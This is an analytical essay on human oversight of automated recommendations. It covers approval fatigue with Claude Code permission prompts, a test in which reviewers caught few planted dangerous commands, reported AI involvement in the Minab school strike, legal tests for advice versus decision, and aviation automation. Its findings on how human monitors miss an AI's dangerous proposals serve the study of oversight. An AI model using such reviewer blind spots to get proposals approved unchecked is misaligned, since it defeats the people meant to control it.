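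When people get too many approval prompts, they first lose the time to consider each one. Then they stop reading them, so they can no longer tell dangerous proposals from good ones. Many users then turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. In those sessions, proposals take effect without a human decision.

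Having a person check commands after the software would have helped very little in this experiment. The automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The people and the software therefore tended to miss some of the same commands.

Asking people for approval less often may work better. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but people are evidently reading the plans. A control room could similarly ask its operator to approve the afternoon's switching plan and let software check each switching step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

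### Losing the people and information needed to disagree

To reject a plausible recommendation, an organisation needs someone whose job is to doubt it, and that person needs facts the planner doesn't have. Press reports suggest that the American military had too few such people and too little such information when it began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026.

The campaign against Iran used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Formally, its output was a recommendation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions" (*Old intelligence and AI?*, Newswav).

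American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, one strike that day destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. O'Connor notes that several news organisations, citing US officials, have blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

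Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut by 90% the Pentagon teams that worked with commanders to make sure targets were military. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the regional command's civilian casualty assessment team went from ten people to one. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review lists the reduced staffing as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and reliance on Palantir's system.

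The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that the targeting process missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share data. Three sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).

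If these reports are accurate, the reviewers could not reliably tell a dangerous proposal from a good one. A reviewer using the same outdated record as the software would also conclude that the site was military, so the review would not be independent either.

The AI's role in the Minab strike is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); these could both be true. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that the new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

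Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say to what extent reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

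Hitting a thousand targets in a day does not necessarily mean that each review was rushed. That pace is one target every 86 seconds, but 125 people each working an eight-hour shift could spend an hour on every target, and staff may have prepared many of them beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small". If so, commanders still had more control over that time than a grid operator has. Physics determines how soon an overloaded line disconnects, but a strike on a building can usually wait for someone to check the target because the building won't move, even if waiting loses the advantage of surprise.

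### What a low override rate can tell

Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, and Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts. Such low figures look like rubber-stamping, but they would also occur if nearly all the recommendations were good. In the symbols used earlier, where *e* is the chance that a proposal is dangerous, *a* the chance that the decider accepts a dangerous one and *r* the chance that the decider rejects a good one,

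override rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)r

One measured number can't determine three unknown ones. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations, ten of them dangerous. Operators in one room examine every recommendation, while operators in the other reject one in a hundred at random.

| | Careful operators | Random rejection (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 | 0.1 of 10 |
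| Good recommendations rejected | 2 of 990 | 9.9 of 990 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Dangerous actions carried out | 2 | 9.9 |
| Planted errors rejected | 80% | 1% |

Planted errors distinguish the two rooms immediately because they measure *a* directly. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of the planted commands, which is somewhat better than rejecting commands at random at the ordinary rate of 3%. After 50 prompts they refused about 5%, which is hardly better than random. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from real users and the other figures come from paid testers.

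Time spent per case is easy to record, but it can only reveal bad review. An operator who spends five minutes on a switching plan may have studied the power flows or been on the phone. A company could learn more by asking a second person to judge a sample of past cases without seeing the planner's recommendation, then comparing the answers. Wagner et al. (2025) would also ask what options and data the reviewer has, and what liability the decision carries.

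Appeal outcomes can mislead when used in place of such tests, as the nH Predict complaint shows. The plaintiffs allege a 90% error rate because over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful here because its source covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

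An override rate can also understate how much influence people have. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish counsellors often shaped the result before the program calculated it. The form had no option for homelessness, for example, so one counsellor would record it as "too much competition" if the main obstacle was the lack of an address. Counsellors may also have skipped some questions because they thought they knew the answers. None of this counted as an override. A grid operator could similarly adjust a forecast until the planner suggested something acceptable, and only an accepted recommendation would appear in the log. A company that wants to know who is deciding should therefore record changes to the inputs as well as overrides.

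### Who takes the blame

When a de facto mandate goes wrong, the log contains the name of the person who approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. The operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over what happened, while the technology's reputation survives. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, similarly argues that requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for flawed algorithms.

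One objection to Elish's claim is that blame often falls on someone or something other than the person who approved the recommendation. The nH Predict plaintiffs are suing the companies, not individual reviewers. In Poland, campaigners, auditors and the constitutional court criticised the system and the government that introduced it, which decided to abolish it by the end of 2019. After Minab, some headlines blamed the AI, which could shield the people who reportedly ignored warnings. Elish's claim is more convincing where one identifiable person, such as a grid operator or a pilot, approves one action that leads to one accident than where thousands of staff process claims.

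Some fear of blame could improve human review by giving the decider a reason to check, but that depends on which mistakes attract the blame. In the Polish job centres, counsellors who worried about blame were safest agreeing with the computer.

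## Where laws and regulators draw the line

Polish counsellors formally decided every profile, but they kept the program's answer more than 99% of the time. A law that treats advice more leniently than decisions has to classify software either by who has the formal authority to decide or by how far the software's output determines what happens. The choice matters to manufacturers because software classed as advice may reach the market without any regulator examining it.

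### American medical software

In the United States, medical software that counts as a "device" comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that advises clinicians out of that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised twice in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

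- Input: it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- Information: it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- Recommendation: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- Independent review: it lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

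Under the input criterion, software can be a device because of the data it analyses, regardless of who makes the decision. Software that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings form a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. Software that drafts a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans is also a device, even though a clinician reviews the plan.

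Under the recommendation criterion, the FDA distinguishes options from directives. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, while a single specific treatment normally does not. When only one drug was suitable, manufacturers used to have an incentive to list worse ones too, because they could then stay exempt, though this would do little for patient safety.

The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. Critics had argued that the 2022 guidance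 imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

This leniency is less secure than an exemption. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw it for a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. The FDA also gives examples but no general method for deciding whether only one option is appropriate, so a manufacturer must judge this in advance for patients it knows nothing about.

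Independent review is the criterion closest to the safety argument. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. A learned model can meet this criterion, but the FDA also describes a tool that would fail even though it was trained on 100,000 cases, gives a list of options and isn't used for urgent decisions. It would fail because its users aren't told enough about its inputs, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

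The FDA treats software that makes urgent recommendations as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation and because automation bias increases under time pressure. It sets no time limit in minutes for "time-critical", but its examples suggest a broad reading. Software that predicts someone's future risk of a heart attack or similar event may benefit from the new leniency, but software that predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours is a device.

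### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

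Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", although a literal reading of the word "solely" would allow it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

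The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender usually could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

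This judgment is the clearest example of a court looking past the formal role. By the same reasoning, a company that sells recommendations to a hospital or an insurer could count in law as making decisions, even if its contract calls them advice. But the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance counts as strong, and it does not distinguish blind reliance from justified reliance.

Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals that use their personal data. It doesn't cover the operator's switching plan for an overloaded line, because the plan isn't a decision about a particular person, even if it blacks out a city.

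### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does cover some power-grid software. Its Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations;
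- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Calling an output a recommendation does not avoid the oversight requirements in Article 14, because that article's reference to automation bias is, if anything, aimed at recommendations.

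The most important distinction in the EU AI Act is whether a system counts as high-risk. One way to qualify is to have a listed use, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. A listed system is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

Whether a system is a safety component depends largely on its official purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as "user assistance" or "performance optimisation". A company selling a grid planner could truthfully describe it as a tool that prevents dangerous overloads or as one that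 helps operators use their lines efficiently.

Calling a planner an assistance tool may not be enough to avoid automatic high-risk obligations. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, assistance tools avoid them if their failure poses no health or safety risk. A company would struggle to show this for a planner that could cause a blackout by recommending the wrong switch. Still, the amendment gives manufacturers a reason to describe safety-relevant advice as mere assistance.

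None of these high-risk obligations apply yet. The July amendment postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
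| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the July amendment moved machinery to a sectoral approach, under which the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. Manufacturers of factory robots should therefore find the substance of Article 14 in those rules, not in the AI Act. The amendment did not cover the GDPR.

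### A drug dose and two minutes

Suppose an intensive care patient's blood pressure is collapsing. An AI proposes a specific new dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a nurse has two minutes to act. The hospital's standing orders allow the nurse to accept or refuse the dose.

In the United States, the software is a medical device if it reads the pressure continuously from the bedside monitor. The manufacturer could try to avoid this classification by having the nurse type in a single reading, and by showing three possible doses instead of one, with the guideline behind each. This might work if the nurse had a day to decide, since the FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include a tool that suggests several intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests. But a nurse with two minutes cannot independently review the basis for the dose, so the software would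 still be a device. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about software that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin.

Device status lets the FDA demand evidence about the software itself, but does not ban the product. Demanding that evidence is sensible when the nurse has so little chance of catching the software's errors.

The dose is important enough to fall under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, since an overdose could kill the patient. It is less clear whether the decision was "solely" automated if a nurse approved it. If nurses accept nearly every dose and have no way to check a dose within two minutes, the patient could argue that their involvement was not meaningful. The patient could also cite SCHUFA and argue that the AI's proposal was itself the decision, but that would stretch the judgment, which concerned credit scores passed to another company.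 When a hospital runs its own software, the gap in legal protection is smaller because the patient can demand an explanation directly from the hospital.

Article 22 of the GDPR might not help a patient much even if it applies. It generally allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent, which a patient in shock cannot give, or under a law serving a substantial public interest. The right to have a human reconsider the decision is also of little use once a drug has been given, though the patient or the family might still obtain an explanation or compensation.

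The AI Act is clearer, but only from August 2028. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice to clinicians. The EU's medical device rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions, which makes that software high-risk under the AI Act. Describing it as user assistance would not change that classification, because the software is itself the regulated product.

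The manufacturer would then have to design the system so that the nurse can understand the proposed dose and reject it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for the nurse's review. It requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An assessor could therefore conclude that two minutes is too short, or accept a screen that shows the current dose, the reason for the change and the maximum safe dose. A "reject" button alone should not be enough, because the nurse also needs an alternative treatment.

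### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how the person and the system share authority. The table paraphrases the levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
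| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, alerting the person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA places a planner that only recommends at level 1B. At level 2A, the planner may carry out actions automatically, but EASA still considers the person to have full authority because they direct the work and can take over. The paper gives detailed guidance for levels 1 and 2, and the demands on the developer rise with the level and with the severity of a possible failure.

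These levels are more informative than a single line between advice and decision, but they describe only how the designers have allocated authority. A system is still level 1B if the pilot accepts every suggestion within a second. The levels also don't cover duties from other sources, such as a pilot's obligation to follow certain collision-avoidance advisories.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put an AI system into service in a role removed from the most dangerous decisions. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes the system, SMART, which predicts congestion by combining about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing. It began work around Washington on 21 September 2026.

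Specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual control facilities. Local managers decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA has two protections against a bad plan. Managers can refuse it, and if they accept it, controllers can still prevent a collision. The second protection works even if nobody notices that the plan is bad, because controllers keep aircraft apart regardless of how they got there. But it isn't fully independent of the plan, since sending too many flights through one area at once increases the controllers' workload.

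The FAA credits SMART with helping to find better routes for 180 flights, only three or four a day. These flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel each. The results don't include how often managers rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to.

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the system until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres without addressing the members' questions about testing and training. If the evaluation began at launch, it had 40 days left to run. Controllers remain responsible for separation, which is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from a bad plan, but this doesn't show how well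 the managers screen the plans.

### Time to verify in nuclear plants

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) have proposed a test that depends less on job titles. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), sorts AI systems by how much their failure would matter and how autonomous they are. The regulators present it as a set of principles, not as requirements or official guidance.

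| | People can verify the output before anyone acts on it | Less opportunity to verify in time |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Most flexibility in deployment | AI needs continuing maintenance to prevent its performance from degrading |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Robust verification of every output | AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures |

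For the more dangerous systems, the regulators distinguish between AI whose output people can verify "within a reasonable time limit" and AI whose output they can't, even if someone could check it in principle. An AI that helps design a safety system is in the first group because engineers can spend months checking its output. An AI that tunes a reactor's control and protection is in the second.

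The nurse's software would fall on the right too, even though it only recommends. Under this approach, the hospital would need a conventional safeguard, such as an infusion pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum. The regulators favour using simpler systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, partly because no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and partly because operators may become complacent.

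Advice can cause harm even when there is plenty of time to consider it. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. Nobody would have classed this AI as a reactor safety system, and each recommendation might have looked reasonable to the engineer who approved it.

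### Formal role or real influence

These tests look at different things, sometimes within the same law.

| Test | Question | What it mainly looks at |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, recommendation | Does the software offer options or give a directive? | Formal role |
| FDA, independent review | Could a clinician check the basis in time? | Likely influence, judged from the design |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly do others draw on the output? | Real influence |
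| AI Act, safety component | What is the system for, and could its failure endanger people? | Stated purpose and possible harm |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can people understand and override the output? | Conditions for real control |
| EASA levels | How much authority does the person keep? | Formal role |
| FAA's SMART | Who approves the plan, and who separates the aircraft? | Formal role |
| Nuclear regulators | Can people verify the output in time? | Likely influence, judged from the design |

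The main argument for classifying a system by its formal role is predictability. A manufacturer knows before selling a product whether it issues commands or suggestions, but can't know how every hospital will use it. If classification depended on influence instead, the same software could count as advising on a quiet ward and deciding on an understaffed one, and its legal status could change with staffing. Influence is also hard to measure from acceptance rates alone. With a clear formal role, everyone at least knows who is accountable for the outcome.

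The argument for judging a system by its influence on decisions is that anyone can write a formal role into a manual. Eding Yi, an academic writing in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), points out that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. Workload and targets can take these away after a regulator has approved the product. A test based only on the formal role would miss this, and would reward companies for keeping a person in the process even if that person could do nothing useful.

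The best compromise for safety-critical systems seems to be the test that the FDA and the nuclear regulators use, which is whether someone can verify the output in time. A regulator can apply this test before the product is on sale, and the result is closely tied to whether the person can really refuse a recommendation. The test also doesn't penalise a planner that people usually follow because it is so often right.

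But people do not always use the time they have. The AI-trained physicians described earlier had more than 12 minutes per case and still did markedly worse when some of the advice contained planted errors. Before approving a system, a regulator could therefore ask for a similar test with the intended users, the real screen and the real time limit. It could then require hospitals and control rooms to repeat the test once staff have grown used to the system.

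Where the test shows that people can't verify the output in time, regulators could adopt Yi's proposal rather than pretend that people can. They would define which decisions a system may automate, which need human confirmation, and which it may make alone in an emergency, with human review afterwards. The nurse's two-minute decision might belong in the last group, but only if the software, the pump's limits and the fallback were good enough to be safe without the nurse's approval.

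## The cost of human response in emergencies: evidence from aviation

A pilot about to hit another aircraft or the ground has far less time than a nurse with two minutes to judge a drug dose. Aviation has a well-documented system for each of the two kinds of collision. Both systems are mostly conventional algorithms, which follow rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance, and neither is an AI planner. They are useful here because the same kind of answer sometimes goes to a pilot, who has to act on it, and sometimes straight to the controls. The difference in results shows what is lost when a person has to carry out a machine's answer.

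### An order that the pilot has to fly

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide, tracks nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. If one becomes a possible threat, TCAS issues a traffic alert so that the crew can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction about vertical movement only, such as to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or to level off. TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the encounter develops.

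TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and then accelerate at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*). A pilot who responds more slowly gets less separation than the system planned for.

Despite its name, an advisory is normally binding. Pilots must follow it at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to the Swiss aviation office's page *Resolution advisories* (BAZL, 2025). In the page's example, an airliner has to break off its approach and climb because a light aircraft is performing aerobatics beneath it. American crews must normally comply too, but they may decline if they believe complying would endanger the flight, or if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear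 of it.

Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory, although it has no effect until they move the controls. The ten-level scale would put TCAS at level 4, because the scale does not account for this duty.

### How pilots respond

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined how pilots respond to advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski, who work at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The recordings contained 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

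The study left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds and judged pilots' responses to the rest in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the advised one at fixed moments after the advisory. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react and then time to accelerate at the expected rate, so a pilot who is still approaching the advised speed can count as complying.

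| Pilot's response | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods give very different figures for how many pilots fly the wrong way. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when its pilot receives a climb advisory. A pilot who reacts exactly as TCAS expects will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method A would count that as the opposite direction and Method B as following. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses, though they would need data recorded on board the aircraft to confirm it. Probably fewer than a third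 of pilots, then, do the reverse of what TCAS orders. But under both methods, little more than half of pilots had followed the advisory after 12 seconds.

Pilots complied least with the advisories that required the most action. By either method, they correctly followed at most about a third of climb and descend advisories. Slow responses alone do not explain this. Under Method B, 35 pilots had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds. Four seconds later, the advisory had ended for 13 of them. Of the other 22, 20 still had not responded and two were manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

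The American figures are similar, even with a more lenient test. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots met this test in 56% of encounters.

Michalski and Drozdowski caution that their study is not well placed to determine whether incorrect pilot responses reduce safety. They did compare the vertical distance between aircraft as they passed. In close encounters with descend advisories, the average was 407 feet when the pilot followed the advisory (four encounters), 295 feet when the response was too weak (twelve) and 60 feet when it was in the opposite direction (two). For one kind of level-off advisory the pattern reversed, with an average of 615 feet for pilots who followed it and 872 feet for those who seemed to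 do the opposite. Most of the pilots in the second group had levelled off late, and the aircraft can be closest so long after a level-off advisory that the pilot's response has little effect on the distance.

### What a lost second costs

Some arithmetic shows the cost of delay more clearly than so few encounters can. Until the pilot acts, the aircraft keeps its current vertical speed instead of the advised one. Counting upward speeds as positive, a climb advisory that the pilot follows late gives up

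**separation lost = (advised vertical speed − current vertical speed) × seconds lost**

If an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), each second of delay leaves it 25 feet lower than it would otherwise be. If it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when it receives the advisory, each second of delay leaves it 50 feet lower, because it also loses 25 feet by continuing to descend.

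Suppose the descending aircraft is 500 feet above another that is flying level, and they will meet in 20 seconds. At 0.25g, changing from the descent to the climb takes about 6.2 seconds, during which the aircraft sinks and then regains the same height. The vertical separation as they pass is then

500 − 25 × delay + 25 × (20 − delay − 6.2)

| Delay before the aircraft starts to respond | Vertical separation as they pass |
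|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 645 ft |
| 5 seconds | 595 ft |
| 7 seconds | 495 ft |
| 12 seconds | 245 ft |
| No response | 0 ft |

Responding two seconds later than TCAS assumes reduces separation by 100 feet, which still leaves these aircraft far enough apart. A pilot who never responds loses all the separation the maneuver would have added. The harm from each second of the delay term *d* in the earlier inequality therefore varies, since the same second may only reduce excess separation or may cause the collision.

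### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

An autopilot could remove both the delay and the missing responses. In 2011, the European air traffic research programme SESAR simulated this for SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, using the same model of encounters for pilots and autopilots. (ACAS is the international name for this kind of system.) The main measure was the *risk ratio*:

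risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with TCAS / chance without it

Londner and Moss define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 100% would mean that TCAS made no difference.

SESAR assumed in its reference case that 20% of pilots ignore their advisories and the rest give exactly the response TCAS is designed for. The resulting risk ratio was 32.3%. The table gives the results when every aircraft with TCAS responds automatically, at an acceleration of 0.25g.

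| Autopilot's delay | Risk ratio if every aircraft follows its advisories | Risk ratio if the same pilots as before still ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 seconds | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 seconds | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| 7 seconds | 22.9% | 38.6% |

With a four-second delay and full compliance, the remaining risk falls by 19.8 percentage points. If the pilots who ignore their advisories continue to do so, it falls by only 1.4 points. More than nine-tenths of the benefit therefore comes from aircraft that would otherwise not have responded, and very little from flying the manoeuvre faster or more accurately. SESAR reached the same conclusion.

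Even when everyone complies, a seven-second delay leaves nearly twice the risk of a four-second one. A slow autopilot can also do worse than the pilots it replaces. With a five-second delay and no improvement in compliance, the risk ratio was 33.0%, slightly above the reference. The autopilot also took five seconds to respond to each later change in the advisory, while the simulated pilots responded to those changes faster.

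The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that a fifth of pilots do nothing. If fewer pilots ignore advisories in real emergencies, the autopilot's benefit is smaller. The full-compliance figures also assume that no crew switches the function off.

SESAR also replayed individual encounters with each kind of response. In one, the aircraft passed 1,050 feet apart with the pilot flying and 800 feet apart with the autopilot. Both distances were safe, but the autopilot's flight was simpler. The autopilot reacted a second sooner and levelled off at a lower altitude, so TCAS did not issue the second advisory that the pilot received.

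Another set of simulations suggests that weak responses, which are common in the radar data, are much safer than no response. In these simulations, a level aircraft had to avoid another climbing from below, whose pilot ignored TCAS. When the level aircraft climbed at the normal rate, the two passed 600 feet apart. When it could climb at only 1,000 feet per minute, they still passed 500 feet apart. With climb advisories disabled, they had a near mid-air collision.

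Airbus already offers an automatic response to TCAS alerts. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic alert arms the function and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then targets a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the permitted range, and returns towards the selected altitude once the conflict is over. The crew can take over at any time. If they do nothing while the autopilot is on, the aircraft still performs the manoeuvre, whereas under the standard procedure it would continue towards the other aircraft.

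Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Airbus has an interest in promoting the function, and the figure measures acceptance rather than collisions, but SESAR's results suggest that acceptance is most of what the function needs to achieve. Availability was a bigger obstacle. Airlines had activated the function on only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service, although many of the others already had the necessary equipment.

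### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or become disoriented and misjudge where the ground is. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Engineers first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the US Air Force's research on automatic collision avoidance, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings can't help a pilot who has passed out, and they also tended to sound too early, which annoyed pilots into ignoring them or switching them off.

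In test dives, pilots were willing to go within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. An earlier warning interrupts manoeuvres they intend to complete, and a later one leaves them almost no time to react, so better timing could not solve both problems.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in September 2014, acts by itself. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map. When between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or assist it. In the first save, the pilot was conscious and also pulled back on the stick, reaching 7g and recovering higher above the ground than the system would have alone.

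Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction and had four confirmed saves by September 2016 (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Two undated counts are higher. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

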